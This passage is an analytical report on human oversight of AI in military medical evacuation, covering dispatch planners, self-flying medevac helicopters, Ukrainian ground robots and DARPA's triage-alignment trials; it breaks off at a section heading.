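An officer who corrects most of a planner's errors can still make the results worse. Suppose a planner gets five orders in 100 wrong, and the officer corrects three of them but replaces four of the 95 good orders with worse ones. If all these mistakes are equally harmful, the results are slightly worse than if the officer had not intervened. With a planner that gets 20 in 100 wrong, the same officer would correct 12 and spoil about three. Officers therefore have to be more selective about overriding a better planner.

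The averages don't justify removing the officer, though. Most of the mistakes may delay a patient by ten minutes, while one of the three corrections may stop a crew from flying into air defences. Counting every error equally would hide this difference.

In evacuation, helicopters report their positions to a dispatch planner and receive orders in return. This weakens Wilson and colleagues' objection to the word "loop". They argue that decision systems have no real loop because no instruction travels back to where the information came from. Their more practical test, which applies to any system, is to ask what effect the human has and whether anyone has evidence of it. Nobody has yet published that evidence for medevac planners.

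An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes Avengers, a Ukrainian platform that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera footage. People still validate the targets, but the article warns that exhausted staff may "rubber-stamp" them. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". In her view, the person making the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the recommendation.

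The danger is real, but a rate of 12,000 a week doesn't prove that it has happened. That is about 71 an hour, so three people on duty around the clock could spend two minutes on each. Whether two minutes is enough depends on what else they can look up. The Cipher Brief article adds that observers have already seen rubber-stamping in Gaza. But Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept.

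Staffing may be more useful to examine. Kahn and colleagues describe a US Army corps in which 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in Iraq. Much of the software's appeal is that it reduces the number of people needed, but some of those people used to notice mistakes. An evacuation cell that halved its staff after buying planning software would risk missing errors for the same reason.

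The main reply to the critics is that supervision can work when people can see and reverse errors. In AtomicOrchid, the coordinator saw on the map that two players were about to receive a pointless new task and prevented it within seconds. In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's videos, six of seven experts noticed the blinking icon for a drone that had failed to return. By contrast, the Patriot crews saw a wrong symbol that looked like a correct one, and the commanders in the Iran war had a database that listed a school as a base.

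Some supervised systems are justified by the danger of delay. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone destroys incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception, because more people could die if it waited for approval during a mass attack. An interception can't be reversed, so this justification depends on keeping friendly aircraft out of the area. Where friendly crews share the sky, the system could shoot them down by mistake, as the Patriot has done.

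### Patients who never appear on the screen

In medical evacuation, the officer can correct many dispatch errors by spotting the bad order on the map and recalling the helicopter. The recall wastes fuel and time, but usually less than letting the flight continue.

A bad dispatch decision may harm a patient who was never given a flight. Suppose the planner refuses a priority patient at 14:00 to keep a helicopter free, and the patient leaves by truck. Every flight that afternoon arrives on time, but at 15:10 the patient starts bleeding heavily on the road. The officer's screen lists only orders, and this patient has none, so it shows no warning. Jenkins's neural network refused about three-quarters of priority patients, so such a planner could produce many cases like this without counting any of them as errors in its own scoring.

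A patient the medic ranked too low doesn't set off an alarm either, and a patient whose request never got through doesn't appear at all. The officer can in principle reverse all of these decisions, but would need a reason to check them.

One remedy is to build the screen around patients instead of orders. It would include everyone the planner had refused or left waiting, and list first those who had gone longest without a check. A patient regulator could then call the medics in that order. With 20 patients waiting and two minutes for each call, one round would take 40 minutes. That is tolerable for most priority patients but too slow for someone who has started to bleed, so the medics would still need a quick way to report that a patient was getting worse.

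Long waits make this more important. The Cipher Brief article puts evacuation times in Ukraine at 24 to 72 hours. An officer there would have time to change most plans, but yesterday's report of a stable patient may be badly wrong today.

The team also has to find out what happened afterwards. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks after an operation whether the decision was right, whoever made it. For a medevac planner, the review has to include patients who went by truck, waited or died before pickup. If the team reviews only completed flights, a planner that rejects difficult cases will appear to perform very well.

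## Who supervises a medevac helicopter that flies itself?

A helicopter's crew acts as a check on the planner's orders. If the planner sends the helicopter into a valley that has filled with fog, the pilots can see the fog and turn back, even if nobody at headquarters knows about it. Several companies are building aircraft that can fly the whole trip without pilots, and somebody else would have to catch this kind of mistake.

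Only someone already holding the controls could correct a flight-control error close to the ground in time. The software therefore has to fly reliably by itself, while people supervise slower decisions, such as which hospital to use and whether to abandon the trip. The supervisor could be a medic on board, a remote crew or the command team.

### What each supervisor can see and do

A medic on board can examine the patient, press on a wound, look out of the window and give the aircraft orders without a radio link. But most medics can't judge whether the aircraft has enough fuel to reach another hospital, and in a crisis they need both hands for the patient.

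A remote crew sees the aircraft's position, instruments and camera images, and can change its route or tell it to wait, even from very far away. AVweb's *Joby, Air Force Demonstrate Autonomous Caravan* describes an exercise in which people in Guam managed a small cargo aeroplane as it flew between the Hawaiian islands, more than 3,800 miles away. A safety pilot sat on board ready to take over, but never had to touch the controls.

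A remote crew could include a doctor. *Watercraft as Overwater Ambulance Exchange Points to Enhance Aeromedical Evacuation* (2024) describes a 2023 exercise off Hawaii in which tablets passed a manikin's medical data between the medics on two helicopters, a ship and a hospital. But a remote doctor who sees a patient's blood pressure falling still needs somebody in the cabin to treat it.

The command team knows about the other patients, the other aircraft and the hospitals, so it can redirect a flight to a hospital with free surgeons. It would do that job worse if it also had to watch each aircraft's cameras.

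The medic, the command team and the remote crew could give the same aircraft conflicting orders. Sikorsky's experimental Black Hawk can take instructions from several people at different points in a mission, according to The Watch's *Pilot-optional UH-60 Black Hawk tested at U.S. military exercise* (2025). Suppose the medic wants the nearest hospital because the patient is bleeding, but the command team knows that hospital's operating theatres are full. Under one workable rule, the remote crew would make the final decision on flight safety and the command team would choose the hospital. In an emergency, the medic could choose a different hospital, but only from a list the command team approved before take-off.

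### Medics and an AI pilot

*Human-AI Interaction in Autonomous Medical Evacuation Helicopters* (Doda, Feigh and colleagues, 2025) describes a Georgia Tech experiment that tested whether a medic can supervise the helicopter while caring for a patient. The 22 participants, all certified as emergency medical technicians, nurses or doctors, played a medic with no aviation training in a simulated helicopter flown by an AI pilot. During the flights they faced a medical emergency, an empty fuel tank, a miscalibrated pressure sensor and an engine failure.

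Doda and colleagues conclude that medical staff can carry out an evacuation effectively with an AI pilot, even when something unexpected happens. They also measured response times and found differences in how the medics perceived and managed the emergencies. That makes sense, because the emergencies require different responses. After an engine failure, a medic who can't fly can do little except secure the patient. A fuel problem may leave time to decide, for example, whether to land at a closer hospital.

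*Human AI Collaboration* (Agbeyibor) describes an earlier round of the research with ten participants, nine emergency medical technicians and one doctor, none of whom had experience of flying or AI programming. Their patient was a baby born at 29 weeks who needed heart surgery at a children's hospital in Atlanta. One flight was routine. On the others, the medics faced an unmarked obstacle at the landing site, a change in the weather or a change in the baby's condition. They used one screen to deal with the AI pilot and another to record the baby's heart rate, oxygen level and blood pressure.

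The participants completed the missions with a reasonable workload, but made more mistakes entering the baby's readings as the flights became more complicated. Supervising the aircraft therefore seems to take attention from the patient. The participants asked for a way to speak to the AI pilot so they could keep their hands free. They also wanted it to explain its decisions better and to recognise when a patient was at a critical stage of treatment.

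These experiments are encouraging, but they are too small to show that the arrangement is safe. Even if all 22 people in the later study had handled an emergency perfectly, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 13% (the upper 95% confidence limit). The research also started from the assumption that the AI pilot would competently handle normal flight and basic problems, so it provides less evidence on whether medics would notice a poor AI pilot than on whether they can work with a competent one.

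The same laboratory's surveillance experiments, in which people who weren't pilots classified ships from a simulated aircraft, give some reason to worry about that. Participants with no AI experience tended to overestimate the AI pilot's ability, while those with experience tended to distrust it. Situation awareness was best when participants had to evaluate the AI's suggestions and could veto them. A medevac aircraft could copy this by prompting the medic to confirm a change of hospital, but it would have to avoid doing so during a resuscitation.

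Software might be able to time such questions to the medic's workload. Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Richard Agbeyibor* summarises later work in which heart rate, breathing and eye movements distinguished high workload from low, which could let an aircraft adapt to the person on board. In a medevac cabin, though, a medic's racing heart and fixed gaze may mean that the patient is getting worse. The medic would then be busiest when the aircraft most needed a decision about the hospital.

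### What the aircraft can do in late 2026

The US Army received its first H-60Mx, a Black Hawk modified to fly with or without pilots, in March 2026. According to the U.S. Army's *US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (2026), it can fly missions completely by itself or with a crew supervising from a ground station. But the announcement also lists these abilities among those Army test pilots were about to check, so it describes what the designers intended more than what the Army has confirmed.

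The evidence for basic flying is better. DARPA (2026), which funded the software, reports that a Black Hawk flew in 2022 with nobody aboard. The software handled everything from the pre-flight checks to the landing, including simulated failures. Military Times reports that the flight lasted 30 minutes.

The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, says in *Sikorsky Completes Integration of MATRIX Autonomy Suite* (2026) that automatic obstacle avoidance and landing-zone detection make flying safe in poor visibility, but the Army had yet to test the helicopter in low visibility, among other conditions, according to AVweb's *Army Receives First Optionally Piloted Black Hawk*. A general told Defense Daily that the Army is using the helicopter to find the best sensors and to prepare for autonomy in other aircraft (*Army's Work With H-60Mx Black Hawk To Inform Bringing Autonomy To MV-75*).

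Sikorsky's test helicopter has come closest to a medical evacuation. In August 2025, a National Guard sergeant with less than an hour's training used a tablet to direct it from a boat 70 nautical miles away, according to Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025). In a separate flight, a soldier on board commanded a simulated evacuation and transferred the patient to a crewed Black Hawk at a rough landing site. A safety pilot was aboard throughout, as US law required, according to The Watch, though Lockheed Martin's announcement doesn't mention this.

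Near Earth Autonomy, a Pittsburgh company, is converting older Black Hawks to carry cargo. It flew its RUC-60 in Tennessee on 19 November 2026. AVweb reports that the helicopter took off and landed by itself, followed the terrain at 300 feet, avoided obstacles and checked rough landing areas for slopes. People on the ground more than 45 nautical miles away ordered it to hold.

An Airbus official told Defense Daily that the company demonstrated another cargo helicopter, the MQ-72C, to the Army in early October (*Airbus Demos Unmanned Lakota For Army*). During the flights in Alabama, the helicopter found its own way round airspace that had just closed. Airbus's programme director said the safety pilot never needed to take over (TechRadar, *'Autonomously commanded from up to 70 miles away'*). Airbus has listed medevac only as a possible extra role (Cushman, 2025, *AUSA 2025*).

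The US military's Africa Command gave Merlin, a flight software company, $500,000 to demonstrate casualty evacuation in Morocco using a single-engine Cessna Caravan with no pilot on board and no continuous control from the ground (AVweb's *Merlin To Test Autonomous Caravan for Military Casualty Evacuations*). The Caravan is an aeroplane, so it needs somewhere to land and can't hover over a patient. El Español's *EEUU convierte Marruecos en su laboratorio militar para evacuar heridos* (2026) gave the date as early December 2026. The plan is to fly to a remote collection site, simulate loading a casualty and fly back.

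| Aircraft | Flight | Patient transport | Who describes the results or plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sikorsky's test Black Hawk | Flew with nobody aboard in 2022 and under a soldier's direction in 2025 | Simulated, with a safety pilot aboard | DARPA for 2022, the manufacturer for 2025 |
| H-60Mx | Delivered in March 2026 for Army testing | None reported | The Army and DARPA |
| RUC-60 | Flew by itself and obeyed hold orders in November 2026 | None reported; built for cargo | The manufacturer |
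| MQ-72C | Rerouted around closed airspace in October 2026 | A possible future role | The manufacturer |
| Merlin's Caravan | Casualty flight planned for December 2026 | Simulated casualty planned | The manufacturer and press reports |

Demonstrations have shown that software can fly a helicopter between two places without a pilot, but not that it can bring a badly injured person out of a battle alive. The flights used cargo or simulated patients, nobody was shooting at the aircraft, and the companies chose most of the tests they announced.

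### When the radio link fails

Sikorsky, Near Earth and Merlin all design their aircraft to keep working without constant contact, because an enemy can jam the radio and remote areas may have poor coverage. Suppose an uncrewed helicopter is in the air when the remote crew's messages stop arriving. A typical sequence might run like this:

1. The software waits for a set time, say 30 seconds, because short gaps are normal.
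2. It checks which stage of the trip it has reached, such as flying out empty or carrying a patient.
3. It follows the instruction that somebody entered for that stage before take-off.
4. The remote crew uses the same instruction to work out where the helicopter should be. The command team warns the hospital and keeps other aircraft out of its way.
5. If the link comes back, the helicopter reports its position and accepts new orders.

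The instruction at the third step has four main forms, and the best one depends on whether there is a patient on board.

| Instruction | Flying out to collect a patient | Carrying a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Collects the patient on time, but the landing site may have come under fire | Reaches the hospital on time, but the hospital may have filled up |
| Hold | Gives the link time to recover, but uses fuel and keeps the patient waiting | Gives the link time to recover, but delays surgery |
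| Return | Saves the helicopter for another attempt, but leaves the patient behind | May take the patient to a base that has no surgeons |
| Land | Avoids collisions, but may lose the helicopter to the enemy | Leaves the patient on the ground, perhaps with nobody to help |

Holding until the link recovers is often the wrong choice with a patient on board. Suppose holding would delay the patient by ten minutes and the link would certainly recover in that time. Flying on to a hospital that turned out to be full would add twenty minutes, because the helicopter would have to go to another one. Holding saves time on average only if the chance that the hospital has filled up since the last message is above 50%. If the chance is 5%, flying on adds an average of one minute, compared with ten for holding.

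Flying into enemy air defences could kill the patient. Sensible instructions for the helicopter might therefore be to continue to the hospital over friendly territory, but to hold before crossing a dangerous area unless someone has reported it clear in the last few minutes.

Merlin's design follows the first rule in the table. If the aircraft loses contact, it continues with the approved plan within limits that people set beforehand, according to Spider's Web's *Powietrzna karetka przyleci bez pilota. Właśnie ją testują* (2026). In Near Earth's hold test, people sent the order to hold over a working link. The test shows that the RUC-60 can follow that order, but it doesn't establish what the aircraft should do if it loses contact.

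The Airbus test raises a similar problem. A helicopter can avoid newly closed airspace only if it receives a message about the closure, because a camera usually can't detect one. If the link fails before the message arrives, the helicopter may fly straight through, however good its route-planning software is. The people who approve the flight could reduce this risk by setting a time when the aircraft's airspace data expires and specifying what it should do after that.

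Once the link is lost, the remote crew and the command team control the helicopter only through the instructions they gave before take-off. This is the purest form of command by intent, and they should choose those instructions as carefully as they decide whether to launch. A factory default can't account for the hospital's position or the patient's likely needs, which differ from trip to trip.

Unlike a remote supervisor, a medic on board can use controls in the cabin, which an enemy can't jam. If the medic has the authority to choose another hospital, a human stays on the loop even when no radio works. This is a strong reason to give medics some control over the aircraft, even though they can't fly it.

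### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine already uses ground robots to evacuate real casualties. In November 2025, a Ukrainian medical battalion described sending an armoured robot called Maul to fetch a soldier who had been stranded with a leg wound for 33 days, after earlier attempts had failed. The trip took almost six hours, and the robot kept going after a mine damaged one of its wheels.

People drive most of these robots remotely, using cameras and a radio or satellite link. This is closer to remote control than to on-the-loop supervision. If the link fails, a self-flying aircraft can carry on to the hospital, but a robot that depends on its driver may stop in the open with a wounded person inside.

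The Ukrainian officer said that robots fail to reach the positions four times out of five, which would make them very unreliable as ambulances. If each attempt had an independent one-in-five chance of success, a unit would need an average of five attempts to reach a casualty, and three attempts would have only about a 49% chance of getting one robot through. The robots are still worth using where the alternative is to send four stretcher-bearers under the same drones. Losing an empty robot to a mine on the way out costs money, but the patient may die if the robot fails on the way back, and the officer's estimate doesn't cover the return trip.

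This is good evidence that soldiers and commanders will accept evacuation without a crew when nothing else can get through. It is much weaker evidence about aircraft, which can't stop when something goes wrong, or about software that chooses its own route.

The US Army wants a more independent machine. In April 2026 it asked companies for an autonomous ground vehicle that could carry at least two casualties and deliver supplies near the front, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army launches CASEVAC drone program to evacuate wounded under fire* (2026). The vehicle could take supplies forward and bring casualties back on the same dangerous trip, though a patient might then have to wait for the next delivery.

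### Fewer people at risk, less care

The main argument for uncrewed evacuation vehicles is that they can go where commanders would refuse to send a crew. HDIAC's *Autonomous Platforms for Casualty Evacuation* (2024), a US defence review, predicts that a large war would bring overwhelming numbers of casualties and contested airspace, both of which would delay care. Autonomous vehicles could collect the wounded without endangering more troops.

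A Black Hawk medevac crew usually has two pilots, a crew chief and a medic. In an invented example, a patient has a 50% chance of surviving without evacuation. If the flight gets through, that chance rises to 90% with a medic on board, or 80% with the patient alone. If the enemy hits the aircraft on the way back, everyone aboard dies. The table shows how dangerous the flight can be before it loses more lives than it saves on average.

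| Who is on board with the patient | Expected lives saved, if p is the chance of losing the aircraft | Worth flying if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Full crew of four | 0.4 − 4.9p | 8% |
| Medic only | 0.4 − 1.9p | 21% |
| Nobody | 0.3 − 0.8p | 38% |

If the software flies as well as the pilots, sending the medic alone is always at least as good as sending the full crew. It is also better than sending nobody as long as the chance of losing the aircraft is below about 9%. Above that, the risk to the medic outweighs the benefit of the extra care. Commanders may weigh lives differently, for instance because a medic who survives can treat many more patients. Still, the example suggests that an aircraft that flies itself should often carry a medic, but not on the most dangerous trips.

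Nobody knows how much care a patient loses without a medic, which is the most important number in that calculation. The Afghanistan evidence on flight paramedics comes from comparing better-trained medics with less-trained ones, so it suggests that care in flight matters a lot but can't show what happens without any. Spider's Web points out that only the flight is autonomous in the Morocco test, and that the aircraft won't treat anyone. Merlin's cabin module provides oxygen, power and places to attach monitors, but a patient with a blocked airway would need a person to clear it.

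The flight itself can also harm the patient. Researchers at MIT's Aerospace Physiology Lab complain that aviation treats patients as "cargo", although acceleration and vibration put stress on the body, especially in fast flight or evasive manoeuvres. Software that learned to fly by delivering water tanks could make a sharp turn that saves a minute but restarts a patient's bleeding. An evacuation aircraft needs limits on how it manoeuvres, and a medic should be able to tighten them during a difficult procedure.

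The second argument, that armies would have more aircraft, depends on what they do with the money and the crews. The Army plans to retire hundreds of older Black Hawks, the kind Near Earth is converting, according to FlightGlobal. Uncrewed aircraft also aren't bound by crew-rest limits, which Near Earth officials give as one reason for a similar Marine Corps cargo project, according to Daigle (2026) in *Uncrewed logistics aircraft avionics wins NAVAIR contract*. But AVweb reports that the Army is cutting thousands of aviation posts while it expands autonomous aircraft. If uncrewed helicopters replace crewed ones instead of adding to them, the number of flights may hardly change, and fewer flights would have people on board who could handle an unexpected problem.

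Patient consent gets less attention than the engineering. A conscious patient may refuse to be strapped into an aircraft with nobody else aboard. Doctors normally treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would want life-saving care. That assumption is more reasonable if the alternative is waiting a day in a trench than if a crewed helicopter could arrive twenty minutes later. Armies could ask soldiers before they deploy and keep their answers with their medical records, but this wouldn't work for the wounded civilians whom Africa Command also hopes to carry.

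Someone also has to communicate with the troops at the landing site. Pilots use the radio, coloured smoke, infrared strobes and hand signals to make sense of a chaotic scene, and FlightGlobal lists replacing the pilot in this role among the challenges that Near Earth and Sikorsky still face. Seapower's *Airbus and Lakota Connector Partners Successfully Execute Fourth Autonomous Flight Test* (2026) describes work on detecting obstacles in a landing zone, but obstacle detection by itself can't establish whether a soldier waving both arms is calling the helicopter in or warning it away from a machine gun in the trees.

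A tablet with a few simple commands could help, since the sergeant in Michigan learned to direct a Black Hawk in under an hour. It would also work over a short-range link if the connection to headquarters failed. But the person carrying the tablet may be the casualty, so whoever approves the flight has to decide whether the aircraft should land if it receives no signal from the ground.

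## Will medics let a machine make triage decisions?

Triage decisions can be much harder to judge than decisions about where to take a patient. If an uncrewed helicopter flies a patient to a hospital with no free surgeons, everyone can agree afterwards that it went to the wrong place. But suppose a medic has time to save either one soldier who is close to death or two others whose wounds are less severe but also fatal without treatment. Some medics would treat the two because that saves more lives, while others would refuse to leave the person who needs help most. If a machine chooses the two, a supervisor who would have chosen the one can't prove that the machine was wrong.

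Some triage errors are easy to recognise, and any doctor could point out that a machine had overlooked a collapsed lung. But experts may agree on every medical fact and still rank the patients differently. Dispatch planners also depend on value judgements, since somebody has to decide how many points each patient is worth in the reward function. Once that is decided, though, a computer can work out which flight scores higher.

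People disagree in the same way about other scarce treatments. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed twenty people about who should receive a kidney. The participants weighed the same facts about a patient differently. They also reasoned in different ways, and some used rules of thumb to simplify the choice.

DARPA (2022) announced In the Moment, a programme to study decisions that have no single right answer. Its central question is whether people are more willing to delegate such decisions to an AI that shares their priorities.

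### Measuring a medic and building a match

DARPA (2023) divided the work between several teams. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology developed ways to measure people's priorities, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research built the AI decision-makers, and CACI ran the evaluation. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. The medic works through scenarios that force a choice between defensible options, such as treating the most badly wounded person or the one most likely to survive.
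2. The researchers turn the answers into a profile of the medic's priorities, which they call decision-maker attributes.
3. They set one AI decision-maker to match the profile and another to differ from it.
4. The medic reviews what each one decided, rates how much they trust it, and says whether they would delegate to it.

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) records the whole spread of a person's choices and compares it with the machine's. Averages alone could hide the difference between a medic who always makes moderate choices and one who swings between extremes. The comparison uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the two spreads and calculates how far each one lies from that average. A result of 0 means the spreads are identical, and on the usual scale 1 means they don't overlap. In a simplified example, a medic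 favours saving more lives in 80% of cases. A machine that does so in 60% of cases has a divergence of 0.03 from the medic, and one that does so in 20% has a divergence of 0.28.

To act on the medic's profile, the system described in Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* uses a language model to score each option on each attribute, then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option closest to the medic's own scores. If the medic scores 0.8 for saving the most lives, and the model gives "treat the two" 0.9 and "treat the one" 0.2, the system picks "treat the two". A supervisor can inspect and dispute those scores, which would be harder if the model only named a patient. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) provides 62 triage scenarios for testing whether a language model can follow a profile like this.

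Cohn and colleagues also used a second kind of decision-maker, from *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*. It looks up earlier triage decisions that resemble the current case and fit the chosen profile, then adapts them.

### The attributes

The main British and American trials measured different sets of attributes, with two in common.

| Attribute | What a high score means | Trials |
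|---|---|---|
| Merit | Gives less priority to patients who are to blame for the situation, such as an injured attacker | British and American |
| Affiliation | Favours patients from the medic's own unit or a similar background | British and American |
| Quality of life | Favours patients likely to function well after treatment | British |
| Quantity of life | Tries to save as many people as possible | British |
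| Personal safety | Puts the medic's own safety first when there is danger | American |
| Search or stay | Looks for more casualties before finishing with the present one | American |

Doctors have long argued about quality and quantity of life. Merit and affiliation are more troubling as grounds for priority, because the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. A medic who treated a lightly wounded comrade before a dying enemy would be breaking the law, even if they made that choice consistently. The British affiliation scenarios avoid this conflict by making the injuries comparable, and a machine in real use would need to consider affiliation only when that was true.

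### What the experiments found

The programme's first test of whether similarity leads to trust found that how closely a machine matched a participant did not significantly predict how much the participant trusted it. This held for both attributes tested, quality of life and the number of lives saved. Cohn and colleagues recruited 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics. They suspected that they had asked too few questions, about 12 for each attribute, and that the scenarios were unclear.

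For the next study, Cohn and colleagues added an estimate of the severity of each casualty's injuries. Participants were more likely to trust and delegate to machines whose decisions matched their own views on saving the most lives, but results for quality of life remained weak. They then developed a new way of scoring the attributes, based on how a larger group had answered the same questions. When they rescored the same data, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

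The new scoring method may well be better, but the researchers adopted it after seeing a disappointing result, so the quality-of-life finding needs a fresh test. A shortage of questions can't fully explain the earlier failure, because the more successful study asked only six questions per scenario. The injury estimates may explain why the results differed. If so, the effect could be weaker on a battlefield where nobody knows how badly each person is hurt.

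In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) tested 263 civilians with no medical training, most of them recruited through Reddit. Participants made a triage choice and later saw a decision-maker face a similar one. When the decision-maker made the same choice they had, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as large. The correlation between agreement and trust was only 0.15 in the Reddit group and 0.22 in a smaller group from Amazon's online labour market (a perfect correlation would be 1).

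Some participants also saw explanations of the choices. Smith and colleagues conclude that these helped most when people already agreed with the machine. But in their estimates, leaving out the explanation lowered trust more among people who disagreed, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) reports two more studies, both with positive results. The first covered six decision-making attributes in a mass-casualty scenario, and the second made the medicine more realistic and added two kinds of AI.

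The most relevant participants for medevac were 64 US military medical staff, mostly combat medics from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues showed them decisions by an AI set to match them, one set to differ and a baseline. Participants tended to trust an AI more when it was more closely aligned with them, but the effect was small. The correlation was 0.22 when the AI matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several, equivalent to about 5% of the variation in trust ratings.

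The effect on delegation looks much larger. When participants had to choose between the matched AI and the baseline, they picked the matched one 85% of the time, and each one-unit increase in the alignment measure multiplied the odds of preferring it by 2.75. The two results are compatible because people use rating scales differently, which weakens a correlation, while a direct choice can reveal even a slight preference.

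The 85% figure is also easy to misread, because Kitware describes the programme's target in two ways. One is raising the preference for matched decision-makers over baseline systems from 60% to 85%, and this preference is what McVay and colleagues measured. But Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same target as raising the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI. Preferring one AI to another doesn't show willingness to delegate, since a medic who would rather keep every decision could still have a preference when forced to choose.

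McVay and colleagues report that people's answers to the written scenarios also predicted what they did in a less structured virtual-reality exercise, including whom they treated first and whom they evacuated. This partly addresses the worry that a few scores can't capture how people make moral decisions, though people could still behave differently with real casualties.

### The British trials

British medics took part in similar trials in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, researchers first measured the participants' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. The participants reviewed decisions by a "lead medic", which was really an AI set to either match or differ from them, and said whether they would trust it enough to delegate to it.

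Dstl's March 2026 account gives no results or number of participants. Langford reported in the UK Defence Journal that the analysis was still under way. The trade publication Pathfinder International refers to "early findings" that alignment could increase confidence in delegating. That claim closely resembles the hope Dstl expressed for the research, so it shouldn't count as a result until Dstl publishes figures.

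The participants learned only after the exercise that the lead medic was an AI. Cohn and colleagues likewise did not tell their participants whether a person or a machine had made the decisions. Withholding this information is useful because it separates the effect of shared priorities from what people already think about AI. But it also means that the British trials tested whether medics would delegate to a colleague who thinks as they do, whereas medics in a real unit would know they were delegating to a machine.

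Knowing this could change their answers a lot. Smith and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and a 2022 study by Cindy Candrian and Anne Scherer, in which people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to another person. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) point to further evidence that people don't always judge humans and AI systems by the same standard. Patients may object even if medics don't. *Who is more trustworthy?* cites many studies in which patients preferred human doctors.

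Suppose 70% of medics would delegate to an unnamed colleague who shared their priorities, and 40% to one who didn't. If learning that the colleague was an AI reduced both figures by 30 percentage points, similarity would matter just as much, but only 40% of medics would delegate even to an AI that shared their priorities. The trials could correctly measure the effect of similarity and still overestimate how many medics would use the system. Researchers could test this simply by telling half the participants at the start that the colleague is an AI and comparing their answers with the rest.

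### Does similarity justify delegation?

The argument for having a machine make triage decisions as the responsible medic would is that, if no outside standard can settle which patient should go first, the medic's judgement is the best standard available. Such a machine carries out the medic's own policy faster, and Dstl hopes this would let medics treat larger groups of casualties. People also choose human deputies partly because they expect those deputies to decide as they would.

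Choosing the machine whose priorities are most like the medic's makes sense when everyone agrees on the medical facts, but the machine also has to get those facts right. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that people deciding whether to delegate should weigh shared values against the accuracy of the delegate's beliefs and the range of actions open to it. Suppose one machine shares all of a medic's priorities but misjudges the injuries in 20% of cases. Another has different priorities in 10% of cases and misjudges the injuries in 5%. If these differences and misjudgements occur independently, and each leads to a choice the medic wouldn't want, the first machine makes the choice the medic would want 80% of the time and the second about 86%. The medic should delegate to the second, even though its priorities are less similar.

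Similarity can also hide a shared bias. A medic who unconsciously favours their own unit will probably find a machine with the same bias sensible. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, clinicians treated agreement with their own judgement as an important reason to trust a system. This can be reasonable, because if a clinician is competent, a system that agrees with them is likely to be competent too. But a machine built to agree with a particular medic provides no independent check on their judgement. It could also repeat that medic's bias across hundreds of patients, whereas the biases of several medics might partly cancel out.

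In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) warn that explanations tailored to a person's own criteria can steer that person's decisions, especially when the explanations are inaccurate but plausible. A medic who cares most about saving lives might accept a bad triage decision if the machine justified it by the number of lives saved.

Cohn and colleagues acknowledge the problem of bias, such as a strong preference for quality of life that pushes severely disabled patients down the list. They propose that personal profiles operate within limits set by medical doctrine and ethics. These limits would rule out the worst profiles if somebody wrote them down and tested the machine against them. Kitware's *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) adds that the system should explain its decisions and keep records for later review, and that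 a human must always be able to override it. Yet Kitware also says that the programme's second phase, which extends the work to cybersecurity, aims at "human-off-the-loop" delegation. Smith and colleagues explain that this delegation is meant for decisions that people can't review quickly enough. An override offers little protection in those cases.

The published trials measure trust and delegation but not what happens to patients, which is an even bigger gap. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) makes willingness to delegate central to the evaluation, but medics could willingly delegate to a machine that lets more people die. DARPA's *When should machines decide* acknowledges this risk when it describes the goal as AI that people can trust "and not be foolish to do so". Researchers can't score the purely moral choices, but they could measure whether the machine recognises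 severe injuries, how long patients wait, and how many patients die who would probably have survived with treatment. Cohn and colleagues list trials in live operational settings as future work.

### Whose values should a team use?

Even a machine that matched one medic perfectly would be a problem for a command team, because its members have different priorities. If each medic had a personal machine, two patients with identical wounds could receive different care depending on who was on duty. This already happens with human medics, but personal machines would preserve the inconsistency even if the army bought the software to reduce it.

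RTX, BBN's parent company, has suggested tuning an AI to match a population of experts, according to Seawaves' *DARPA taps RTX to attune AI decisions to human values*. That could work where the experts mostly agree, but if they are divided, their average may not represent any of them. If half the team would always treat the two soldiers and half the one, a machine set to the midpoint would have no clear basis for choosing either.

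Voting doesn't always settle who should go first. Suppose the brigade surgeon ranks three patients A, B, C, a patient regulator ranks them B, C, A, and a platoon leader ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever patient goes first, a majority would have preferred another. Political theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. Somebody with authority has to break the deadlock, and the brigade surgeon is the obvious choice. The programme has no tested answer yet, and Cohn and colleagues leave alignment with whole teams to future research.

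### Settling the values beforehand

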